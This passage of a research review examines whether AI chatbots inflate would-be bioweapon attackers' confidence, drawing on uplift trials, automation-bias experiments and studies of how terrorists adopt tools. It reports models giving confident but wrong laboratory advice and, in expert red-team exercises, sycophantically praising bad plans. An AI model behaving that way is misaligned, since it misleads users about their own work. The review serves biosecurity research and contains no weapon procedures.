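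Test scores may have encouraged the optimism. A co-author of the trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial suggests that access to o3 does not bring a novice close to a virologist's ability, but a would-be attacker is more likely to hear about the test score than about the trial, and the score could easily give the opposite impression.

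Learning the result changed the forecasters' opinions about risk only a little. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters gave a new estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. A major outbreak was one that caused at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

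Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. The median risk estimate rose to 0.7%. The fivefold gain in laboratory success only roughly doubled the estimated risk, presumably because an outbreak depends on much besides laboratory skill. The question did not separate the attempt rate from the success rate, so it is unclear whether forecasters expected more people to try.

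### Wrong advice behind some of the failures

The original analysis of molecular cloning made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Of the 60 AI users who requested any materials, it counted 56 as having requested the correct ones, yet only 12 completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues found this count too generous because many of the 56 had requested several candidates that included the right ones.

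Laboratory notebooks showed what people had used. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials, and another four had the right materials but the wrong method. That left the 29 people mentioned earlier, whom the reanalysis counted as having a workable plan. The other 31, just over half, could not have succeeded however careful or skilled their bench work was.

This is a false affordance with a measurable drawback. The models gave answers detailed enough to act on, and novices acted on them. It also changes how to interpret the AI group's faster progress, since some of its members were pursuing a dead-end approach. The generous count applied to both groups, so it did not necessarily favour either.

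If all 60 had followed a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did (41%), about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. This rough estimate of the bad plans' effect is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may have been more able to begin with.

Newer models avoid several of these mistakes, as noted earlier, and cope much better with the poorly written questions that novices tend to ask. These findings concern the quality of the models' advice and do not show what a new group of novices would do with it in a laboratory, where some would still contaminate their samples or give up.

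### Confidence on computer-based problems

The most detailed measurements of confidence come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study by Scale AI and SecureBio. It covered eight sets of biology problems, the longest allowing 13 hours of work. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on the longer coding problems, usually one each. Participants recorded at regular intervals their best answer so far and their confidence in it.

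Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is larger because it is a ratio of odds. Accuracy of 5% means odds of one to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

The gain did not appear on every task. On one long virology problem, the AI group scored 0.53 and the internet group 0.58, which the researchers considered similar. They suspect that giving both groups the key scientific paper removed most of the benefit AI could have offered. An omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models also make the result harder to interpret.

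Confidence rose along with accuracy, and AI users reported higher confidence than the internet group at every stage. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, shows whether confidence rose by the right amount. A well-calibrated person who is 80% confident in each of many answers gets about 80% of them right.

Both groups were badly overconfident, though AI users were less so. When participants said they were 100% confident, AI users averaged about 45% accuracy and the internet group, which had no AI, averaged about 35%. AI users also did better at every confidence level above 40%.

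People who are better calibrated can still make more confident mistakes if they feel confident more often. By these figures, 55% of the AI users' fully confident answers were wrong, compared with 65% of the internet group's. At those rates, AI users would make more confident mistakes in total if they were fully confident more than about 18% more often (65 divided by 55). For example, if the internet group were fully confident in 20 of every 100 answers and the AI group in 40, the internet group would make 13 confident mistakes and the AI group 22. For attacks, that total could matter more than the average user's calibration, since each confident mistake could lead someone to start or continue a project in error.

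Being overconfident in an answer is also different from trusting AI too much. On most of the problem sets where the study could compare them, the models working alone beat the novices who were using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the models scored 0.61 and the AI-assisted novices 0.42. About 83% of AI users tried to verify the models' answers, and the study found that people who deferred more tended to do better. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, would have helped them here, but in the cloning task novices would have done better to doubt the advice. In both settings they seem to have had trouble telling good advice from bad.

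People also seem to have misjudged why AI helped. When asked which kind of help was most useful, 35% chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information and only 12% chose spotting errors. But in participants' written responses, AI access was associated with a 37-point rise in the share that corrected a major error, and with no significant change in independent explanation or research. A language model classified the responses, and the interval around the 37-point figure runs from about six to 67, so this evidence is suggestive at best. If the finding is right, even people who correctly believe that AI helps them may rely on it for the wrong things.

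### Programmers and test-takers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers worked on real tasks averaging about two hours, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. They expected AI to make them about 24% faster, and afterwards they thought it had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. A later METR report on a survey of AI use (METR, 2026) puts the average gap between belief and measurement at 40 percentage points.

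The slowdown result is dated, since the tools are from early 2025. The gap between perceived and actual speed is more relevant here, because the programmers were experts working on familiar material and had just done the tasks, yet their estimate of how much AI helped barely fell.

In the laboratory trial, by contrast, using AI did lower people's opinion of it. The kind of feedback may explain the difference. A novice whose cells die can see that something has gone wrong, but a programmer who finishes a task in two hours and 20 minutes can't tell that it would have taken two hours without AI. If so, people lower their estimate of how much AI helps when they see a failure, but not when AI slows them down without their noticing. An attacker would get both kinds of feedback at different stages of a project. Months of planning and reading may feel productive, while a failed experiment is much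 harder to ignore.

Knowing about the gap may make people more cautious when they estimate their gains. In METR's survey, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had changed the value of their work, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier finding in mind. METR also says an early look at public output suggests that the survey's highest estimates are too high.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) recorded how useful, easy to use and intelligent participants expected a language model to be, and how they rated it on those qualities after working with it. It also tracked their confidence in their own ability to work with the model, logged their behaviour and graded what they produced. It concluded that users' evaluations reflect their expectations more than the model's performance. If so, someone convinced that a chatbot can do almost anything may still think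 so after mediocre results, at least when the results are not obvious failures.

The way a chatbot presents its answers could also affect confidence. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten reasoning problems like those in the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer, some saw its full reasoning before the answer, and some saw a summary of the reasoning beside the answer. Those who saw summaries performed about as well as those who saw only the answer, so if the summaries made answers more convincing, they did so without improving performance. All three groups had AI, so the study cannot measure uplift.

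### Measured biological uplift in late 2026

The earliest public trials found little benefit from AI. In 2024, RAND compared plans for biological attacks by teams with and without a chatbot and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With AI, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant.

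The evidence that AI helps with written work has since become much stronger. The Scale AI and SecureBio study found large gains for novices using 2025 models. Anthropic's 2026 tests found a significant gain for biologists with doctorates, who scored 0.64 out of one on a planning exercise with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully workable. Specialists may therefore be gaining at least as much as novices. This matters because the earlier calculations suggested that extra attempts by capable people add most to expected harm.

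Novices don't always gain when the task is open-ended. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an early 2026 article, describes exercises in which Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to get help with biological threats from the companies' models. According to the article, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, partly through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model could raise perceived uplift without raising ability by praising a bad plan.

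The Active Site trial of mid-2025 models is still the best public evidence on physical laboratory work. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues did not expect newer models to change the results quickly. After seeing the 2025 result, they gave a median prediction that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. These figures may be too low, because the forecasters gave them before the reanalysis showed how many failures had begun with bad plans.

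Measurements lag behind the models because trials are slow and expensive. According to METR's essay on the trial, it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year. A product launch can immediately change what people think AI can do, while the most recent laboratory evidence covers models that are more than a year old.

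Even up-to-date tests leave developers uncertain. Transformer reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the company said it was not sure how uplift on an evaluation translated into real-world uplift.

### What volunteers can show about attackers

None of these trials measured whether AI makes anyone more willing to start a harmful project. The laboratory trial comes closest, because participants could choose which tasks to attempt, and more of the participants with AI started them. But the researchers supplied the tasks, which were harmless. Some tasks became available only after participants succeeded at another, so part of the difference in starting could reflect ability rather than belief.

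The trial also could not show much about persistence, because participants earned wages and a bonus for completing the study. On average, they attended 37 of the 39 sessions. Twelve people in the internet group and 13 in the AI group fell below the attendance threshold, so access to AI made no visible difference to who stayed. Attackers have no such wage, and Righetti estimated that only about a third of would-be bioterrorists who put in a month's work would continue to three months. The trial cannot show whether a belief in AI that had no effect on paid volunteers would keep an unpaid attacker going.

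The researchers provided a safe, fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, and nobody had to hide anything, which would make volunteers more successful than attackers. But the rules barred participants from studying at home or asking other people for help, and the trial ended after eight weeks. Four in ten AI users never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a chatbot work out what had gone wrong. A determined attacker could take longer and learn to use the tools better. According to METR's essay, it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effect on biological work.

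We can learn even less about motive from volunteers. Transformer notes that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Most of those graduates would be more capable than a novice with a chatbot, so doubt about their own ability is mostly not what keeps them from attacking.

Volunteers are more informative about how people judge AI's help once they are using it. What someone intends to do with the result probably makes little difference to how hard it is to spot a wrong answer, the gap between confidence and accuracy, or the effect of a visible failure. An attacker may be less able than a volunteer to correct a mistake, since asking a specialist to check the plan would risk exposure.

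But averages from randomly assigned groups may not apply to new entrants. Hong and colleagues chose at random who would use AI, whereas new entrants are by definition people who already believe that AI makes an attack feasible. Their beliefs are likely to be extreme, and may survive failures that would discourage a typical student. If one person in 1,000 held such an extreme belief, a trial with 153 participants would have an 86% chance of including none of them.

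## Experiments on over-reliance and misplaced confidence

The researchers who ran the uplift trials could not control when a chatbot gave bad advice, and the novices often had no way of recognising it. Psychologists who study automation can build an aid that fails at chosen moments, give people a reliable way to check it, and count how often they follow it anyway. Most of these experiments predate chatbots and concern cockpits or forecasts, but they are better evidence than the biology trials on when people trust a machine too much or too little.

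### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, defined the terms that researchers still use. "Use" is a person's choice to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on automation too heavily, which can lead people to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions. Unlike in "AI misuse", the word does not imply bad intentions. "Disuse" is neglecting automation that would have helped.

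False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they are hard to avoid when the real event is rare. Suppose a fire alarm catches every fire but also goes off on 1% of days without one. If there is a fire on one day in 10,000, about 100 of every 101 alarms are false. Someone who learns to ignore the alarm will nearly always be right, but will also ignore it when there is a fire.

Trusting automation too much or too little can be disastrous. In 1995 the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew failed to notice for at least a day before the ship ran aground. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give a 1988 example of disuse, in which the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress,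 rejected this. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, note that researchers have often found both errors among operators, so we can't assume that people given an aid will trust it too much.

### A simulated flight with a fallible aid

Automation bias is a form of misuse. The best-known experiment on it is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), which compared people with and without a computer aid in a simulated flight. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

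Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they also watched a set of gauges and a map. Over eight trials, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

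An error of omission is missing an event because the aid did not announce it. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 3% of the same events. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction that other information contradicts, whether or not the person checked that information. Students followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

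The 1999 paper's abstract says that people without the aid outperformed people with it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the NASA report shows that the aid improved performance overall:

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no instruction | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
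| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other rows from the total. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. If people relied just as heavily on a worse aid, it would do more harm than good once it failed on about one event in five. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably rely less on a worse aid, but it helps explain why deferring to AI seemed to help novices with computer-based biology problems but hurt them in the cloning task, where the advice was often wrong.

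On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain why they followed it. However, those who believed more strongly that the aid made them more accurate tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (about 0.6). That belief is a form of perceived uplift, and these correlations are some of the most direct evidence that it is associated with worse checking. But they come from only 39 students and cannot show that the belief caused the errors.

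Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the computer gave a false engine-fire message. Researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. People may therefore fail to check even when they sincerely describe themselves as careful.

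In a second experiment in the NASA report, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Working in pairs did not significantly reduce either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced errors of commission. Students given this explanation followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for students given ordinary training. The ordinary training already included a warning that the aid was fallible. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes resembles that warning, so it may not do much to make users check.

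### Searching the internet and feeling knowledgeable

People can also overestimate their own knowledge after using a tool. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments in which some people searched online for explanations of things such as how tornadoes form or why Swiss cheese has holes. These people then rated their ability to explain unrelated topics more highly than people who had not searched. They concluded that people mistake information they can find on the internet for their own knowledge.

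Fisher and colleagues did not test how well people could explain anything, so they could not show that the ratings were too high. *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* (Mattes and Pieschl, 2022) describes a later experiment by Pieschl that scored people's answers. People who used the internet and people who worked from memory were both overconfident, the internet users more so. But the extra overconfidence applied only to the questions for which they had used the internet, which counts against the most surprising part of the original claim, that it carries over to unrelated questions.

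Mattes and Pieschl had 166 people write explanations with and without the internet. People predicted how good each answer would be, wrote it, and then rated it, on a scale with a maximum of seven. Before writing, they overrated their answers by an average of 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it. Afterwards, they overrated them by 0.55 and 0.25. The differences between the two conditions were small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts evidence in the predicted direction alone.

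People judged themselves more accurately when Mattes and Pieschl showed them how the answers would be scored. Some of the apparent overconfidence therefore came from participants and researchers having different ideas of what a good answer should contain. Novices planning a technical project have a similar problem, because they may not know what a complete plan includes.

Other experiments support the original claim more strongly. In studies by Adrian Ward, reported in *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, people took one test with Google's help and then predicted their score on a second test without it. They expected to do better than people who had not used Google, but did no better. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found across four experiments that people who searched for explanations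 rated their ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching.

In Eliseev and Marsh's last experiment, people saw a list of search results with short previews before reading the explanations, but did not search themselves. They became as confident as people who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh suggest that the previews made the later text feel familiar, and that people mistook this familiarity for understanding.

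Researchers have had more trouble replicating a related claim. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported in 2011 that difficult questions make people think of computers and search engines. Another team failed to reproduce the result in 2018, and Sparrow objected that the team had shown participants the same words repeatedly. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a Google Stroop* reports a further replication, which did not find conclusive evidence of the effect. The claim concerns what comes to mind rather than confidence, so the failure to replicate it is not direct evidence against Fisher and colleagues.

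Searching online seems to make people somewhat overconfident about the topic they searched for, but the evidence that this overconfidence spreads to other topics is mixed. The effect could matter before an attack begins, because believing that one understands a subject is close to what Bandura called an efficacy expectation. People could become overconfident by searching long before chatbots existed, so only the extra confidence that AI gives them, beyond what a search engine would, counts as perceived uplift.

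A chatbot could add to misplaced confidence. Many answers open with a short overview, which might create the same feeling of familiarity as a search preview. Like the reasoning summaries that Fernandes and colleagues tested, the overview might do this without making people better at the task. A sycophantic chatbot may also praise its user's plan, which a list of search results does not do.

### How knowledge of AI affects reliance on it

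Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested who is most likely to trust AI too much. They studied 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

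Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI using quiz questions, experience with AI tools and programming, and how much they had heard about AI. They expected people with a little background to rely on AI most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits. The results roughly matched this expectation. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. This rate peaked at 25% among people with a middling background and was lowest, at 16%, among those with the most.

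Reliance on AI peaked near the average score, so the people who relied on it most were ordinary members of the public. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is less certain because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

These percentages include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not error rates. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5, so many had good reason to want advice. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Doubt about their own ability may therefore influence whether people change their answers as much as a high opinion of AI does.

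In a later comparison, Kahn and colleagues distinguished between following good and bad advice. In 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The survey participants followed wrong advice in 9.0% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rates were about 18% and 8% in rounds where the AI was wrong.

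Both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The public failed to follow correct advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%. Some participants may have been sure of their first answer rather than suspicious of the AI. Even so, a would-be attacker who resembled them would ignore a lot of useful advice and follow some wrong advice.

The reason the cadets did better is unclear. They knew more about AI and had some training in its use, but they were also better at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds, where they got 77% correct and the other group got 52%. Knowledge of AI did not significantly predict errors once the analysis accounted for the difference between the groups. This does not contradict the curve in the earlier study, because the later analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall in errors as knowledge increased.

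The cadets were also more enthusiastic about AI than the public was, but less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people. Someone can therefore be enthusiastic about AI without deferring to it. This matters for attackers because enthusiasm might be enough to make someone start a project, while deference affects how they handle bad advice once they have started.

### Why people sometimes abandon an algorithm

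People can quickly lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human's, and rewarded them based on the accuracy of the forecasts they chose. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

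Other experiments show the reverse preference. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement, though its review of earlier work suggests some exceptions. People relied more on friends than on algorithms for recommendations of books, films and jokes. People who imagined themselves as patients were more willing to follow a recommendation to have an operation if it came from a doctor than if it came from a computer. People also turned to human judgement after seeing an algorithm err.

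These findings are compatible if people initially expect algorithms to do well on questions with a correct answer, then lose much of their trust after seeing mistakes. If so, people planning an attack would be most inclined to trust AI before they had used it for anything difficult, because technical questions usually have correct answers and they would not yet have seen it fail on them.

The students in the flight simulator kept following an aid that they knew made mistakes, which is harder to explain. One likely reason is that the aid was already there, they were busy with the joystick, and checking it took effort. They did not have to choose between advisers, whereas the participants in *Algorithm Aversion* had to decide whose forecasts to bet on, which gave them a reason to think about past errors. A person could therefore doubt a chatbot in general and still accept its next answer while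 concentrating on something else.

People may also forgive an algorithm if they have some control over it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Chatbot users can rephrase a question, challenge an answer or ask for another version, so they may be slower to give up on a chatbot than on a fixed forecasting formula. They may also blame a failure on how they asked.

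### How far the results apply to attackers

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers gave people both the task and the aid. No participant decided to take on a dangerous project because an aid existed. The results are therefore better evidence about whether attackers would notice bad advice, and how long they would persist, than about the attempt rate. The internet search studies come closest to the decision to start, but confidence about explaining tornadoes is very different from confidence about killing people.

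If attackers are prone to automation bias, their success rate should fall whenever the AI is wrong about something they could have checked. The effect on harm is less clear. An attacker who assumes there is no hazard because a chatbot did not mention one makes an error of omission, and the resulting accident could injure neighbours as well as the attacker. False alarms could add to this danger, because someone who has seen a chatbot attach warnings to many harmless questions may ignore a justified one.

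The 65% rate for following wrong instructions is not a good estimate for attackers. The students knew their gauges were perfect, so they could always have found the error. Novices following bad technical advice often have no comparable way to check it. They might follow wrong advice more often than the students did, but mainly because they could not tell it was wrong, so greater vigilance would not help much.

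Secrecy makes checking even harder, since attackers can't easily show a plan to an outside expert. Accomplices may not solve this problem, because they help only if they bring independent knowledge. The second crew member in Skitka's experiment had the same training as the first, saw the same instructions from the same aid, and also had sums to do. A small group of novices who all consulted one chatbot would be in much the same position.

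Repeated failure could correct a false belief, as *Algorithm Aversion* suggests and as the fall in AI users' ratings during the Active Site trial seems to show. This depends on the attacker blaming the AI. Chong and colleagues (2022), cited by Horowitz and Kahn, found that people often blame themselves for an AI's poor advice and keep relying on it. Novices may be especially likely to do this. They could also blame only one version of the model and wait for the next, which may well be better.

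The differences between groups in these experiments are small compared with the uncertainty about how many people will attempt an attack. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the most reliant people changed their answers about a quarter more often than those who knew least about AI (25% against 20%). The top of Righetti's range for the attempt rate among science and engineering graduates is 100 times the bottom. Even if attackers relied on AI exactly as the survey participants did, we could infer very little from that about how many attackers there will be.

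## How people and violent groups choose new tools

In the experiments on over-reliance, researchers gave people an aid and watched how they used it. Outside experiments, people have to decide whether to adopt a tool, usually before they know how well it works. Business researchers have studied that decision for decades, partly because companies kept buying computer systems that their staff didn't use. There is less research on how criminals and terrorists choose tools, and some of it borrows from the business studies.

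### Usefulness and ease of use

In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) proposed that two beliefs largely determine whether people accept a computer program. Researchers call this the technology acceptance model. Perceived usefulness, which is very close to perceived uplift, is the belief that the program would improve one's performance at work. Perceived ease of use is the belief that using the program would take little effort.

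Davis developed six questionnaire items for each belief and tested them in two studies, with a total of 152 users and four programs. In the first study, people reported how much they currently used a program. In the second, they predicted how much they would use one in future. The correlations, where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect relationship, were:

| | Perceived usefulness | Perceived ease of use |
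|---|---|---|
| Current use, as reported by users | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Future use, as predicted by users | 0.85 | 0.59 |

Usefulness had a significantly stronger relationship with use than ease of use did in both studies. Davis's analysis also suggested that ease of use may increase use partly by making a program seem more useful. If that is true of chatbots, their plain-language interface could raise perceived uplift, because asking about virology takes no more effort than asking for a recipe.

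Davis relied on users' own reports of how often they used a program, which weakens the evidence. Someone who has just called a program useful may overstate how often they use it in order to sound consistent. People may also come to see a program as useful because they already use it a lot, in which case the belief results from adoption rather than causing it.

In *Measuring System Usage*, Straub, Limayem and Karahanna-Evaristo (1995) compared people's reports of how much they used a program with computer records and found that the two were not strongly related. Beliefs about the program were related to reported use, but distinctly more weakly to recorded use. They considered whether earlier support for the technology acceptance model might be an artefact of self-reporting, but also gave explanations under which the model would still hold.

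Self-reports of use are hard to judge partly because "use" can mean different things. In *Biases in Retrospective Self-Reports of Time Use*, 401 managers and professionals reported using a computer system for an average of 3.9 hours a day. The logs showed 2.7 hours of active use and 4.0 hours of being connected. On average, people either overstated their active use by more than an hour or gave a good estimate of their connected time.

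The same doubt applies to anything attackers say about AI. Someone who boasts on a forum that a chatbot is planning his attack may have hardly used it. Even heavy use of a chatbot doesn't show that someone has started a weapons project. The technology acceptance model is about tools for work that people already have to do, so it better explains why an existing plotter would consult a chatbot than why anyone would become a plotter.

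### A cheap trial of the wrong thing

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers argued that people adopt an innovation sooner if they think it is better than what they have now (he called this relative advantage) and if they can try it on a small scale first (trialability). It also helps if the innovation fits their values, is simple to understand and produces results that other people can see.

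A free chatbot's advantage over a search engine is obvious within minutes, because it answers the specific question someone asked and then answers the follow-up. People can also try it without commitment, since they don't have to buy equipment, recruit an accomplice or explain themselves to a supplier.

An easy trial of a new tool is informative only about the task someone tries. When hybrid maize reached Iowa in the 1930s, a farmer could plant it in one corner of a field and look at the harvest before risking the rest of the farm. That trial was useful because it was the same task on a smaller scale. A would-be attacker who tries a chatbot on an essay, some computer code or a broken boiler can only guess whether it would be as good at guiding months of laboratory work. Success at the easy tasks could make that guess worse, because it makes the chatbot seem more capable of help it can't actually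 give.

The weapon itself is hard to try out, because testing it is expensive and dangerous and may attract the police. So someone can become very confident in the chatbot long before they have any evidence about the weapon. Rogers's theory suggests that many people, including people with violent intentions, will use chatbots, but it doesn't suggest that many will go on to adopt difficult weapons.

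### What people believe about punishment

Criminologists have tested whether people's beliefs follow the facts in crime, a setting closer to attacks. According to deterrence theory, people commit fewer crimes when they expect punishment to be more certain, more severe or quicker. Tougher policing can deter crime this way only if people notice it.

Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005), in *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban US counties by telephone. They asked about punishment for murder, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary, and compared the answers with actual punishment levels in each county. Using five measures of punishment for each crime, they made 20 estimates of whether perceived levels were higher where actual levels were higher. Two were positive and statistically significant, one was negative and significant, and the other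 17 were not significant. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 would be significant by chance alone if there were no relationship.

Most of these residents presumably had no plans to rob anyone, so they had little reason to know their county's record on robbery. Offenders might be better informed, but *Arrested Development* (Pickett and Roche, 2016) reports that several studies had looked for a link between actual and perceived risk and found none. The criminologists Robert Apel and Daniel Nagin had dismissed those results on methodological grounds, but Pickett and Roche consider that dismissal premature.

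One such objection is that people are bad at putting numbers on risk. Someone might say "30%" or "60%" almost at random yet know which of two crimes is more likely to lead to prison. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research (2022)* therefore compares rankings instead of percentages, again using answers from 1,500 people in 54 urban counties. The rankings did not match actual punishment levels either. The data seem to come from the same survey, so this finding addresses the objection but does not replicate the original result.

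Kleck (2016), in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, criticizes researchers who compare crime rates between places for all treating actual punishment as a good proxy for perceived punishment. Misuse researchers would make a similar mistake if they concluded from a trial with a small measured uplift that attackers will see little point in using AI, because most attackers will never hear of the trial.

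Personal experience changes beliefs. Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, estimated that being arrested for a crime raises an offender's perceived probability of being caught by 6.3% compared with getting away with it. Experienced offenders responded less, as one would expect of people who already had plenty of evidence. The effect also seems short-lived. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026), which uses two long-running studies of young people, found a fairly large change in perceived risk soon after an arrest and a small, non-significant change among those whose arrest was less recent.

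A failed experiment might affect an attacker's opinion of AI in much the same way. It would probably do more than any published study to convince them that the chatbot had misled them, but the lesson might fade over the following months. This analogy compares two quite different kinds of belief, and nobody has tested it on attackers.

### How violent groups choose weapons

Jackson (2001), in *Technology Acquisition by Terrorist Groups*, applied the research on companies to terrorism. He listed influences on a group's decision to seek a new technology, including its leadership, structure, money, people, contacts with outside sources, age and the pressure it is under. He also considered the obstacles to absorbing an unfamiliar technology once a group has it. A terrorist group, like a company, can buy a machine that none of its members can run. Perceived uplift would mostly influence the decision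 to seek a weapon, but it could also lead a group to underestimate the difficulty of absorbing the technology, if members assume that a chatbot will fill in for the specialist they lack.

Adam Dolnik, in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2007), described terrorist groups as generally conservative, making small changes to weapons they already know. Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known exception. Dolnik attributed some exceptions to a group's attachment to particular weapons or to innovation itself.

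A review of terrorist innovation by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) cites the terrorism researcher Gary Ackerman's view that a series of smaller enhancements can carry a weapon over a performance threshold without one great invention. By that standard, a chatbot could be important without suggesting anything original, if it helped with enough minor problems. The review also cites another researcher, Paul Gill, who counts a creative idea as innovation only once a group has put it into practice. Chatbots produce ideas very easily, so we should expect them to increase the number of schemes people discuss far more than the number they carry out.

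Researchers have proposed two lists of what attackers look for. In 2007 Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman, who study how to prevent crime by removing opportunities, proposed that terrorists prefer weapons that are multipurpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe (MURDEROUS). Audrey Kurth Cronin's list in *Power to the People* (2020) covers technologies more generally and includes being cheap, simple to use, easy to conceal, mature, commercially available and customisable. Neither list has been properly tested empirically, and Broekaert and Clarke, writing on Islamic State's use of AI, describe the wider debate about why terrorists adopt technology as unsettled.

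Although a chatbot meets most of Cronin's criteria, a biological weapon meets very few, and having a chatbot doesn't make the weapon more reliable or safer to handle. But a chatbot can make the weapon look simple, reliable and safe to someone who has never worked with one. Attackers choose weapons based on how the weapons look to them, so a preference for simple weapons would not protect us from someone who has come to think a difficult weapon is simple.

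### Counting attempts to obtain CBRN weapons

The Violent Non-State Actor CBRN database collects known cases of individuals and groups pursuing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Righetti cites figures from it showing 581 attempts to obtain a weapon, 263 of them successful. That 45% success rate is far higher than the one-in-thousands chances in his own model.

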